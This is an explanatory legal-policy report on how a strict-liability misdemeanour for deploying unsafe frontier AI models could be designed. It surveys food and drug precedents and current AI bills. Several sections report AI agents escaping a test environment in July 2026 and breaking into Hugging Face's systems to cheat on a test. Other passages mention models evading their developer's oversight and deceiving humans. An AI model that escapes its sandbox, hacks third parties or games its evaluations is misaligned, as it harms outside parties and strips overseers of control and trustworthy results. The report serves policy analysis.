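# Designing a strict-liability misdemeanour for deploying unsafe frontier AI models

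## What is a strict-liability misdemeanour, and why consider one for AI?

A strict-liability misdemeanour is a minor crime that a prosecutor can prove without showing what the accused knew, intended or should have known. The best-known American examples come from food and drug law, under which a jury once convicted the president of a supermarket chain over rodents in one of its warehouses. An AI version would make it a misdemeanour to deploy a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) that fails a legal safety condition. Congress has enacted no such offence, but it has used this kind of crime for more than a century to regulate products that buyers cannot check for themselves, and that experience is a natural starting point for designing an AI offence.

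### Crimes, civil violations and the guilty mind

When a company breaks a regulatory law, the government can usually bring either a civil or a criminal case. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Basic Information on Enforcement* compares the two. In a civil case, the government need only show that its account is more likely true than not. The usual result is a money penalty, an order to fix the problem, or a settlement in which the company need not admit that it broke the law. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A conviction establishes wrongdoing, and the judge can send a person to prison, which the EPA considers the main difference between criminal and civil law.

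Under section 3559 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, an offence is a felony if its maximum sentence is more than one year in prison, and a misdemeanour if the maximum is one year or less but more than five days. The classification depends on the sentence the statute allows, not the one the judge imposes, so someone who pays only a small fine for a crime with a three-year maximum still has a felony conviction.

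Most crimes also have a mental element, which lawyers call mens rea. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) explains its usual levels with the example of a drinking glass at a rooftop restaurant. A patron who throws the glass at a rival fan in the street acts purposefully. One who drops it over a crowd, sure that it will hit somebody though that isn't the goal, acts knowingly. One who leaves it on the ledge, aware that it may well fall, acts recklessly. One who leaves it there without noticing a danger that a reasonable person would have noticed acts negligently. If the offence were one of strict liability, the patron would be guilty if the glass hit someone, regardless of their state of mind.

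Strict liability is common in civil regulation but exceptional in criminal law. The EPA describes environmental civil liability as strict, while the environmental crimes it investigates mostly involve people who knew the relevant facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) explains that when a criminal statute doesn't mention a mental state, judges ordinarily read one in, typically knowledge. They don't do this for "public welfare offences", which concern potentially harmful goods or activities and usually carry small penalties. Even then, the accused must know that he is dealing with something dangerous enough to attract regulation, though he need not know the particular fact that makes his conduct illegal. A drug wholesaler, for example, can be guilty without knowing that a label is wrong, but he must know that he sells drugs. A company that trains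 frontier models would have trouble denying that it knew this much about its own product.

### The food and drug model

A drafter would most likely copy the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Section 331 of title 21 of the U.S. Code prohibits a long list of acts "and the causing thereof". The first is introducing into interstate commerce any food, drug, device, tobacco product or cosmetic that is adulterated or misbranded. Later entries include refusing entry to an inspector and failing to register. Under section 333(a)(1), any person who violates a provision of section 331 faces up to a year in jail, a fine, or both. The wording is the same as when the Supreme Court quoted it in 1975.

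Neither the first entry on the list nor the penalty clause for the basic misdemeanour contains a word like "knowingly". Congress added a mental-state requirement where it wanted one. One entry in section 331 covers only a "knowing and willful failure" to comply with a notification rule, and section 333(a)(2) creates a felony for repeat offenders and for people who intend to defraud or mislead.

The offence also doesn't require anyone to be harmed. Food is adulterated if it consists partly of filth, or if someone has held it in insanitary conditions where filth may have got in. But a seller who received the goods in good faith, with a signed guaranty from the supplier that they were lawful, escapes the penalty.

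The Act applies to "any person", including a corporation, so it was once possible to argue that only the company is guilty when it ships a bad drug. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged the company and Joseph Dotterweich, its president and general manager. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts, although nobody had proved that he knew of the shipments. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that a corporation can act only through people, and that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction commits the offence. He admitted that this could be hard on some defendants, but he thought Congress had preferred to put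 the hardship on people who at least have the opportunity to find out about the danger, rather than on a public that is helpless against it. He declined to define who has a responsible share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress must speak clearly before a court convicts an officer for an act he neither took part in nor knew about.

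Thirty-two years later, *United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to the head of a much larger business. John Park ran Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971, and when they returned in March 1972 the building was cleaner but still held contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty to five counts. Park went to trial, where he testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive than they were doing. The jury convicted him and the judge fined him $50 a count. An appeals court reversed the conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict without any "wrongful action" by Park, but the Supreme Court restored it. The Court held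 that prosecutors make their case by showing that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. The one limit is that if an officer produces evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was not.

Lawyers now call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and they disagree about how strict it is. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in Park, agreed with what he took to be the majority's negligence standard, but complained that the trial judge had in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. The FDA takes a stricter view, describing liability "without proof that the corporate official acted with intent or even negligence" in a passage that the law firm Emord reproduces. In 1948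 the Senate voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, which could have settled the matter, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped the amendment. Powerlessness is clearly a narrower excuse than a due-diligence defence, under which the accused is acquitted if he proves that he took all reasonable care. The drafters of an AI statute could include such a defence or leave it out, but they would do better to decide than to leave jurors guessing, as in Park.

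### Frontier models and the harms in view

A frontier model is harder to define than a drug, because the "most capable" models change every few months and a criminal statute needs a threshold that companies can know in advance. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 and added heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Compute is sometimes a poor proxy for danger, but a developer can measure it. *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper, gives the reason for regulating such models and not only their uses: a general-purpose model's underlying capabilities can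 be a threat, whatever its maker intended it for. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. The most prominent American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Legislators are concerned with much larger harms than a contaminated bale of flour. The California act addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. These include incidents in which a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

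Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describes how AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI was testing the models internally with reduced safeguards, so an offence limited to public release would not have covered the episode.

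### The case for the offence, and the main objection

The most practical argument for strict liability is that it makes an offence easier to prove. Evidence of what a developer knew about a model's dangers is mostly inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues that outsiders cannot realistically prove negligence, because a handful of developers keep their design, training and testing records to themselves. It was arguing for civil liability after a catastrophe, but the difficulty is worse in a criminal trial, where the standard of proof is higher. There may also be no guilty mind to prove, since generative AI can produce outputs that diverge from its creator's intent, as the online law and policy journal Just Security notes. Strict liability would remove the need to prove a guilty mind, but prosecutors would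 still have to prove that the model failed the safety condition, and a dangerous capability is much harder to demonstrate to a jury than rodent contamination.

Another reason to consider the offence is that it exposes executives personally. The congressional committee behind the 1938 Act said some manufacturers had regarded the earlier criminal penalties as "substantially a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". A rich AI company could also treat a fine as a business expense, but not a jail sentence for its chief executive. Jail is a real risk, since two executives received three-month sentences under the doctrine in a case that reached a federal appeals court in 2016. The ethicist Amy Sepinwall expects executives who face punishment for a company's crimes to monitor the company more closely, but Hasnas rejects this prediction in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*.

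A conviction also publicly marks conduct as wrong. After the July break-in, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. He argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction condemns the conduct and can come with orders to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme. This argument is in tension with the others, because courts have tolerated crimes without a guilty mind partly on the ground that conviction does "no grave damage to an offender's reputation", as the Supreme Court put it in 1952. The legal case for not requiring proof of fault therefore weakens as the stigma of conviction grows.

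The main objection is that the offence can convict defendants who took care. Slabe opposes strict criminal liability for AI harms for this reason, and would acquit a company that proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Hasnas argues that negligence rules reward care, because a careful person escapes punishment, while strict liability discourages the activity itself and so suits activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. If executives face punishment whether or not they take care, he argues, they will put less effort into preventing violations and more into hiding them.

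The force of this objection depends on the safety condition. Hasnas criticises a rule that would punish executives for nearly any crime by an employee, but a developer has much more control over a model's release than over the honesty of thousands of staff. If the condition is something the company can check beforehand, such as whether it has completed a required test, a careful company runs little risk of conviction. If the condition is that the model must not turn out to be dangerous, a company could test for months, miss a danger nobody knew to look for, and commit a crime by releasing the model. The Supreme Court defended public welfare offences on the ground that the accused could usually prevent the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect. That is a fair description of a company keeping rats out of a warehouse, but it is doubtful for a developer trying to predict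 everything a new model can do.

### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone writing the offence would have to settle at least these points:

- The act. Deployment might mean public release only, or also use inside the developer's own company. The statute could also reach those who cause a deployment, as section 331 does for drugs.
- The condition. Guilt could depend on a missing approval from a public authority, or on the model's failure to meet a stated safety standard.
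- The penalty. Within the one-year ceiling, Congress would have to choose the fine and the jail term, decide whether officers face them as well as the company, and say whether proof of reasonable care is a defence.
- Escalation. Repetition, knowledge of the danger or actual harm could each turn the misdemeanour into a felony.
- The relation to civil law. An agency might seek civil penalties for the same deployment, before a prosecution, alongside it or in place of it.

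## Which AI laws and bills already carry criminal penalties?

No legislature has yet made it a misdemeanour to deploy an unsafe frontier model, and no prominent proposal would do so without proof of fault. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union rely on civil or administrative fines. Members of Congress have proposed several crimes for AI developers since late 2025, but each requires a guilty state of mind, and the best known is a felony with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The most similar offence was in a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

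### The enacted frontier laws rely on fines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets the state attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur it by failing to publish a required document or report a serious incident, by misleading the public about risk, or by breaking its own published safety framework. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. The act counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

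An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury provision in August 2024 after objections from industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. The provision would have punished lies about safety, not unsafe releases, and perjury requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false.

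New York came closer to banning unsafe deployment, though only with civil penalties. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027.

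The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, the maximum is 7% or €35 million. But the Commission can fine a model provider only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It therefore has to show more about fault to impose an administrative fine than an American prosecutor would to win a conviction for a strict-liability crime.

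Legislators have mostly aimed AI-related criminal penalties at people who misuse the technology. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* describes a similar bill that would punish people who use AI to impersonate someone for money. These crimes involve intentional wrongdoing, as crimes usually do, whereas the proposals aimed at developers have to deal with harm that nobody at the company intended.

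### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Developers would then need a federal charter and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), final approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to greatly speed up AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that ban covers developing, possessing and funding such a system, as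 well as deploying it inside or outside the company.

In their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar give the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison for a person and the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, for a company. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties apply to the pause as well as the ban, so a person who released a frontier model during the pause could commit a serious felony even if the model did no harm. In a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Under federal food law, however, a first offence without fraud carries at most one year in prison.

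The sponsors' summary does not specify a mental state. According to a Reason article opposing the bill, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A recklessness requirement might protect executives less than it appears to, because the sponsors said when they introduced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and automate research towards smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. An executive who kept such a model running after the bill became law would have trouble persuading a jury that he had never considered the risk of a violation.

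The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes its chances as slim in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. If Congress hasn't enacted the bill by 3 January 2027, when the current two-year term ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar seems to be planning for that. In November he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

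### The hacking bill

The other main federal proposal grew out of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which exposed a gap in the federal computer-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*), but nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the law "as the statute exists today" for such a case. The attorney Elimu Kajunju was more hopeful about prosecution, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly plead ignorance, since after several of them every developer knows what its agents might do.

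Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incidents, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he blamed the difficulty on intent requirements written for human offenders and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. But most of his suggestions concerned civil law, so his testimony is weak support for a strict-liability crime.

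Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes its main terms. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it had failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator (whoever runs the agent) would be liable for damage from reckless use. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could both bring cases.

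"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the developer's offence has the least demanding mental-state requirement of the proposed federal crimes. That requirement may be even easier to meet in practice, because by Kajunju's reasoning any frontier developer now ought to know that its agents can hack. Most of the argument at trial would then be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. A due-diligence defence under a strict-liability statute raises the same issue, but the company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough, whereas under the Hawley–Murphy bill prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they fell short.

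Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, but the length of the sentence would depend on how the amendment fits into the existing statute. For damage to computers, that statute grades a first offence by fault. A hacker faces up to ten years for damaging a system on purpose and up to five for doing so recklessly, provided the harm passes a threshold such as $5,000 in losses. Someone who deliberately breaks in and causes damage faces up to one year, with no mental state required for the damage itself. An AI offence built on the same provision could be a misdemeanour, but it would not be a strict-liability offence because it would require that the developer "should have known".

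Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October, according to Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reported its introduction the same day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Support from both parties gives the bill better prospects than the superintelligence ban, but Roll Call found that most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee put more weight on competing with China. The day before the hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding", but nobody can be prosecuted for breaking them.

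### Federal bills that rely on money

Hawley is also the lead sponsor of the *GUARD Act*, a bill on chatbots and children that the U.S. Senate referred to its Judiciary Committee in October 2025. As introduced, it would add two crimes to the federal criminal code. One covers anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot, knowing or recklessly disregarding that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The other requires the same mental state and covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Making a chatbot available is close to deploying a frontier model, and neither crime requires proof that a child came to harm.

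The maximum penalty for each crime is a fine of $100,000 per offence, with no jail term. Federal law classifies a crime without a jail term as an "infraction", one step below a misdemeanour. The bill's civil provisions require companies to verify users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions. Breaching them also carries a penalty of up to $100,000, and the civil penalty clause contains no mental-state requirement. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove knowledge or recklessness, to a higher standard of proof, to obtain the same maximum sum as in a civil case, and would add only the stigma of a conviction.

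The federal proposal closest in structure to a strict-liability deployment offence may not create a crime. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), another Hawley bill, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company that left an untested model on the market for 30 days would face at least $30 million in fines, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Legisletter's summary mentions neither a mental state nor jail.

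The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The firms would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. Such an order can stop a dangerous deployment faster than a prosecution could, since a trial comes only after the event.

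### Florida's plan to treat companies as accomplices

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a state crime for AI companies whose chatbots aid crimes. His office had opened a criminal investigation in April into the role of AI in a shooting at Florida State University, and had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports that the plan covers companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. It builds on Florida's law of complicity, under which a person who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. A convicted company could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of its business. Nair is apparently one of the AI "minds" that write for the site Forkast,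 so these details should be treated with some caution.

The mental state that the proposal would require is unsettled. Accomplices are ordinarily guilty only if they meant to help the crime happen, which a chatbot's maker almost never does. Nair reports that companies would also be liable for failing to fix loopholes they know about, which suggests a requirement of knowledge. A company would be an accomplice only if somebody had committed a crime with the chatbot's help. Releasing a model that could help build a biological weapon would therefore not be an offence until someone used it to commit a crime, and an attack by an AI agent acting alone might not count, because there would be no human criminal to assist. For this reason, Slabe argues for a new offence tied to the harm itself, so that prosecutors need not fit an AI's conduct to the definition of an existing crime. Uthmeier's office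 was still working on the text with Florida legislators in September.

### Canada and Italy

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27. The act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm, among other duties, and made breaching these duties an offence. Prosecutors would not have had to prove a guilty mind, but due diligence would have been a defence. Canadian courts call this strict liability, and use "absolute liability" for offences that allow no such defence. Under the more serious of two procedures, a company would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. Individuals would have faced fines but no jail.

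The bill would have created a separate, more serious crime of making an AI system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the system then caused such harm. An individual could have faced up to five years less a day in prison, and a company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue. The bill therefore combined a lesser offence that needed no proof of fault with a greater one that did. It never became law because it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

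Italy has gone further by legislating, but the planned offences will require fault. Article 24 of Law 132/2025, which came into force in October 2025, requires the government to create new offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. The omission must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security. The offences are to cover intentional and negligent omissions, which rules out strict liability. The government must also take account of how much control the accused really had over the system.

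Article 24 of the Italian law instructs the government to define the offence and set its penalty by decree, and nobody can be prosecuted for such an omission until it does. Parliament gave the government twelve months. A drafter citing Italy as a precedent should therefore check whether the government has issued the decree. The law did create one AI crime directly, but it applies to people who harm others by spreading deepfakes without consent.

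### The provisions compared

| Law or bill | What it targets | Mental state | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing or misleading disclosures; breach of the developer's own framework | None in general | Civil, up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Breach of transparency and reporting duties | None in general | Civil, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
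| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of model providers' duties | Intent or negligence | Administrative, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building or deploying banned or paused systems | Recklessness or intent | Up to 20 years; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Developers: knew or should have known; operators: recklessness | Criminal and civil, under the hacking law | Announced October 2026 |
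| GUARD Act, criminal part | Offering chatbots that endanger minors or encourage violence | Knowledge or recklessness | Fine up to $100,000 per offence | Introduced October 2025 |
| Florida proposal | AI assistance with a crime | Unsettled | Fines, restitution, monitor, suspension | Early draft, September 2026 |
| Canada, regulatory offence | Breach of duties for high-impact systems | None, with a due-diligence defence | Fine up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue | Lapsed January 2025 |
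| Canada, serious offence | Making a harmful system available | Knowledge or recklessness | Up to five years less a day | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Omitting safety measures, with concrete danger | Intent or negligence | For a decree to set | Crimes depend on a decree |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Deploying without taking part in federal testing | None mentioned | At least $1 million per day | Introduced September 2025 |
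| AI Kill Switch Act | Models the government considers too dangerous | Not applicable to orders | Order to slow or shut down | Unveiled July 2026 |

None of these provisions creates a misdemeanour without a mental-state element. Canada's regulatory offence and the American Risk Evaluation Act would both need a jail term to qualify. The American bill would be easier to convert because deployment is already the act it prohibits. Congress could add a maximum jail term of one year to the daily fine and state that no proof of intent, knowledge or negligence is required. However, the resulting offence would punish a company for skipping the federal tests, not for releasing a model that turned out to be dangerous.

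## What exactly would the offence prohibit?

The offence would, at its core, prohibit any person from deploying an unsafe frontier AI model. Civil laws and bills already define most of these terms, but the definitions differ enough that the choice between them would decide whether a particular release is a crime. The most defensible version of an offence that requires no proof of fault would prohibit putting a frontier model into use, inside or outside the company, before the developer has met a condition that it can check for itself.

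### "Deploy"

The narrowest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley sponsors with Senator Richard Blumenthal. According to the bill summary site Congress Docket, the bill defines deploying a system as releasing it, or providing access to it, outside the developer's custody. This plainly covers a company that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy. It less certainly covers a company that lets customers send questions to a model over the internet, because the model stays on the developer's servers and a defence lawyer could argue that it never left the developer's custody. Courts resolve genuine ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused, so a drafter should mention remote access by name.

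This definition also leaves out a company's internal use of its models, which is a large omission now that developers use their models to build better ones. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research and development.

An early print of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate's website, defines deployment more broadly, as using a model or making it "foreseeably available" to one or more third parties for use, modification or copying. Both a trial with a single customer and a release of weights would count. The word "foreseeably" might even cover a developer that guarded its weights so badly that somebody was bound to steal them, though the bill treats theft separately, as an incident the developer must report.

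But the early print excludes training and evaluating the model. OpenAI was evaluating its models when their agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so even this definition would probably not have covered the incident. Slabe would count "putting a system to use internally" as deployment. He clearly wants his offence to cover such incidents, but a court might doubt that testing a system is putting it to use.

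| Text | Access through an interface | Release of weights | Company's own use | Company's own testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act, early print | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slabe's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it also bans development |

Current frontier AI laws require developers to plan for the risks of internal use. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a report before deploying a model, but must assess the risk from internal use in its general safety framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amended RAISE Act takes the same approach, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the risks to manage include a model getting around its developer's oversight. These duties don't specify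 when internal use becomes unlawful, which a deployment offence would have to do.

Defining deployment to include tests would not work, because a developer required to complete certain tests before deploying a model would commit the crime by starting them. To cover the Hugging Face episode, the statute would need a separate clause on testing, which might prohibit running hacking tests in an environment connected to the internet.

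### "Frontier model"

New York has now adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's count of operations includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Otherwise, a developer could stop its main training run just below the threshold and do the rest as fine-tuning.

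A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies will use over 10^26 operations to train models that are no longer near the frontier. The law was not meant for these companies, but they would commit the offence if they deployed their models without meeting its conditions. As training methods improve, a developer may also be able to build a dangerous model with fewer operations than the statute specifies, and the offence would not cover it.

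The early print of the RAISE Act added a cost test, so training had to use more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If the price fell to 50 cents, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations without passing the cost test. The combined threshold therefore rises as computing gets cheaper, which keeps ordinary companies out but also means that the law stops applying to models as capable as those it used to cover. The cost depends on prices "as reasonably assessed" by the developer, which is a loose measure for a criminal offence.

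That version also covered models produced by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can reproduce much of a large model's ability with far less computation, so a statute based only on the number of operations would not cover the smaller model. But the definition requires the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and jurors could reasonably disagree about whether a model meets that requirement.

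Revenue measures a company's ability to comply, but it doesn't measure the danger of its model. A well-funded laboratory with no products could build a highly capable system and stay below $500 million in revenue. Releasing the same model could also be lawful one year and a crime the next, only because the company's sales had grown. Revenue is therefore better used to set the size of a fine than to decide who is guilty.

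A definition based on capability would target the danger most directly. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, defines a frontier model partly as one with capabilities sufficient to cause catastrophic harm. This works in a civil statute that applies only after a catastrophe, because the harm proves the capability. But a prosecutor who charged a company before any harm had occurred would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the model could have caused a catastrophe.

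### The capability definition in the superintelligence bill

Early wording for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how a capability definition could cover existing products. According to Stan, the Act defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar was wider, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the earlier wording would arguably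 have banned a product already on sale.

The bill also bans "precursor" traits, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Reason article opposing the bill focuses on this part, especially the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. It concedes that the meaning of "greatly" is open to argument, but points out that "automate", a word the sponsors use of today's models, has no such qualifier. According to Roll Call, other traits include the capacity to deceive humans and to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A broad reading of the deception trait could cover almost every model on the market, since a chatbot that bluffs in a card game has deceived a human.

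The sponsors seem largely to intend the bill to cover current systems. In the September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, they cite the July incident at OpenAI and criticise the company for taking nearly two weeks to notice it. They also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if a model outran its safeguards, and present the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. The proposed agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if no existing system had them. Some people in the industry agree with the aim. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future" in a statement quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

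*Reason* also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but this objection is weak because food law has long punished insanitary storage before anyone falls ill. The overlap with existing models is more serious. Legislators may choose to ban today's frontier systems, but if the crime requires no mental state, companies need a definition they can use to identify which of their models are illegal, and "could lead to" does not provide one.

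### Three meanings of "unsafe"

A statute could define a model as unsafe if it has caused harm, if it creates an unreasonable risk of harm, or if its developer has not met a stated condition.

The early version of the RAISE Act defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts with limited human intervention and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a human attacker was involved, the developer's activities must have made the attack "substantially easier or more likely". Tsalidis's model bill uses a similar scale but adds up deaths and damage over 12 months, so many small incidents could amount to a catastrophe.

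Actual harm works badly as the basis for a misdemeanour, though it is a natural basis for compensation because somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose two companies run identical tests and release equally dangerous models, and a terrorist uses only one of them. Only that model's developer would be guilty, and neither company could have known on the day of release which it would be. Causation would also be hard to prove. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, and so does the federal transparency bill in the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026). If a criminal statute copied this exclusion, prosecutors might have to show that an attacker could not have found the same help with a search engine.

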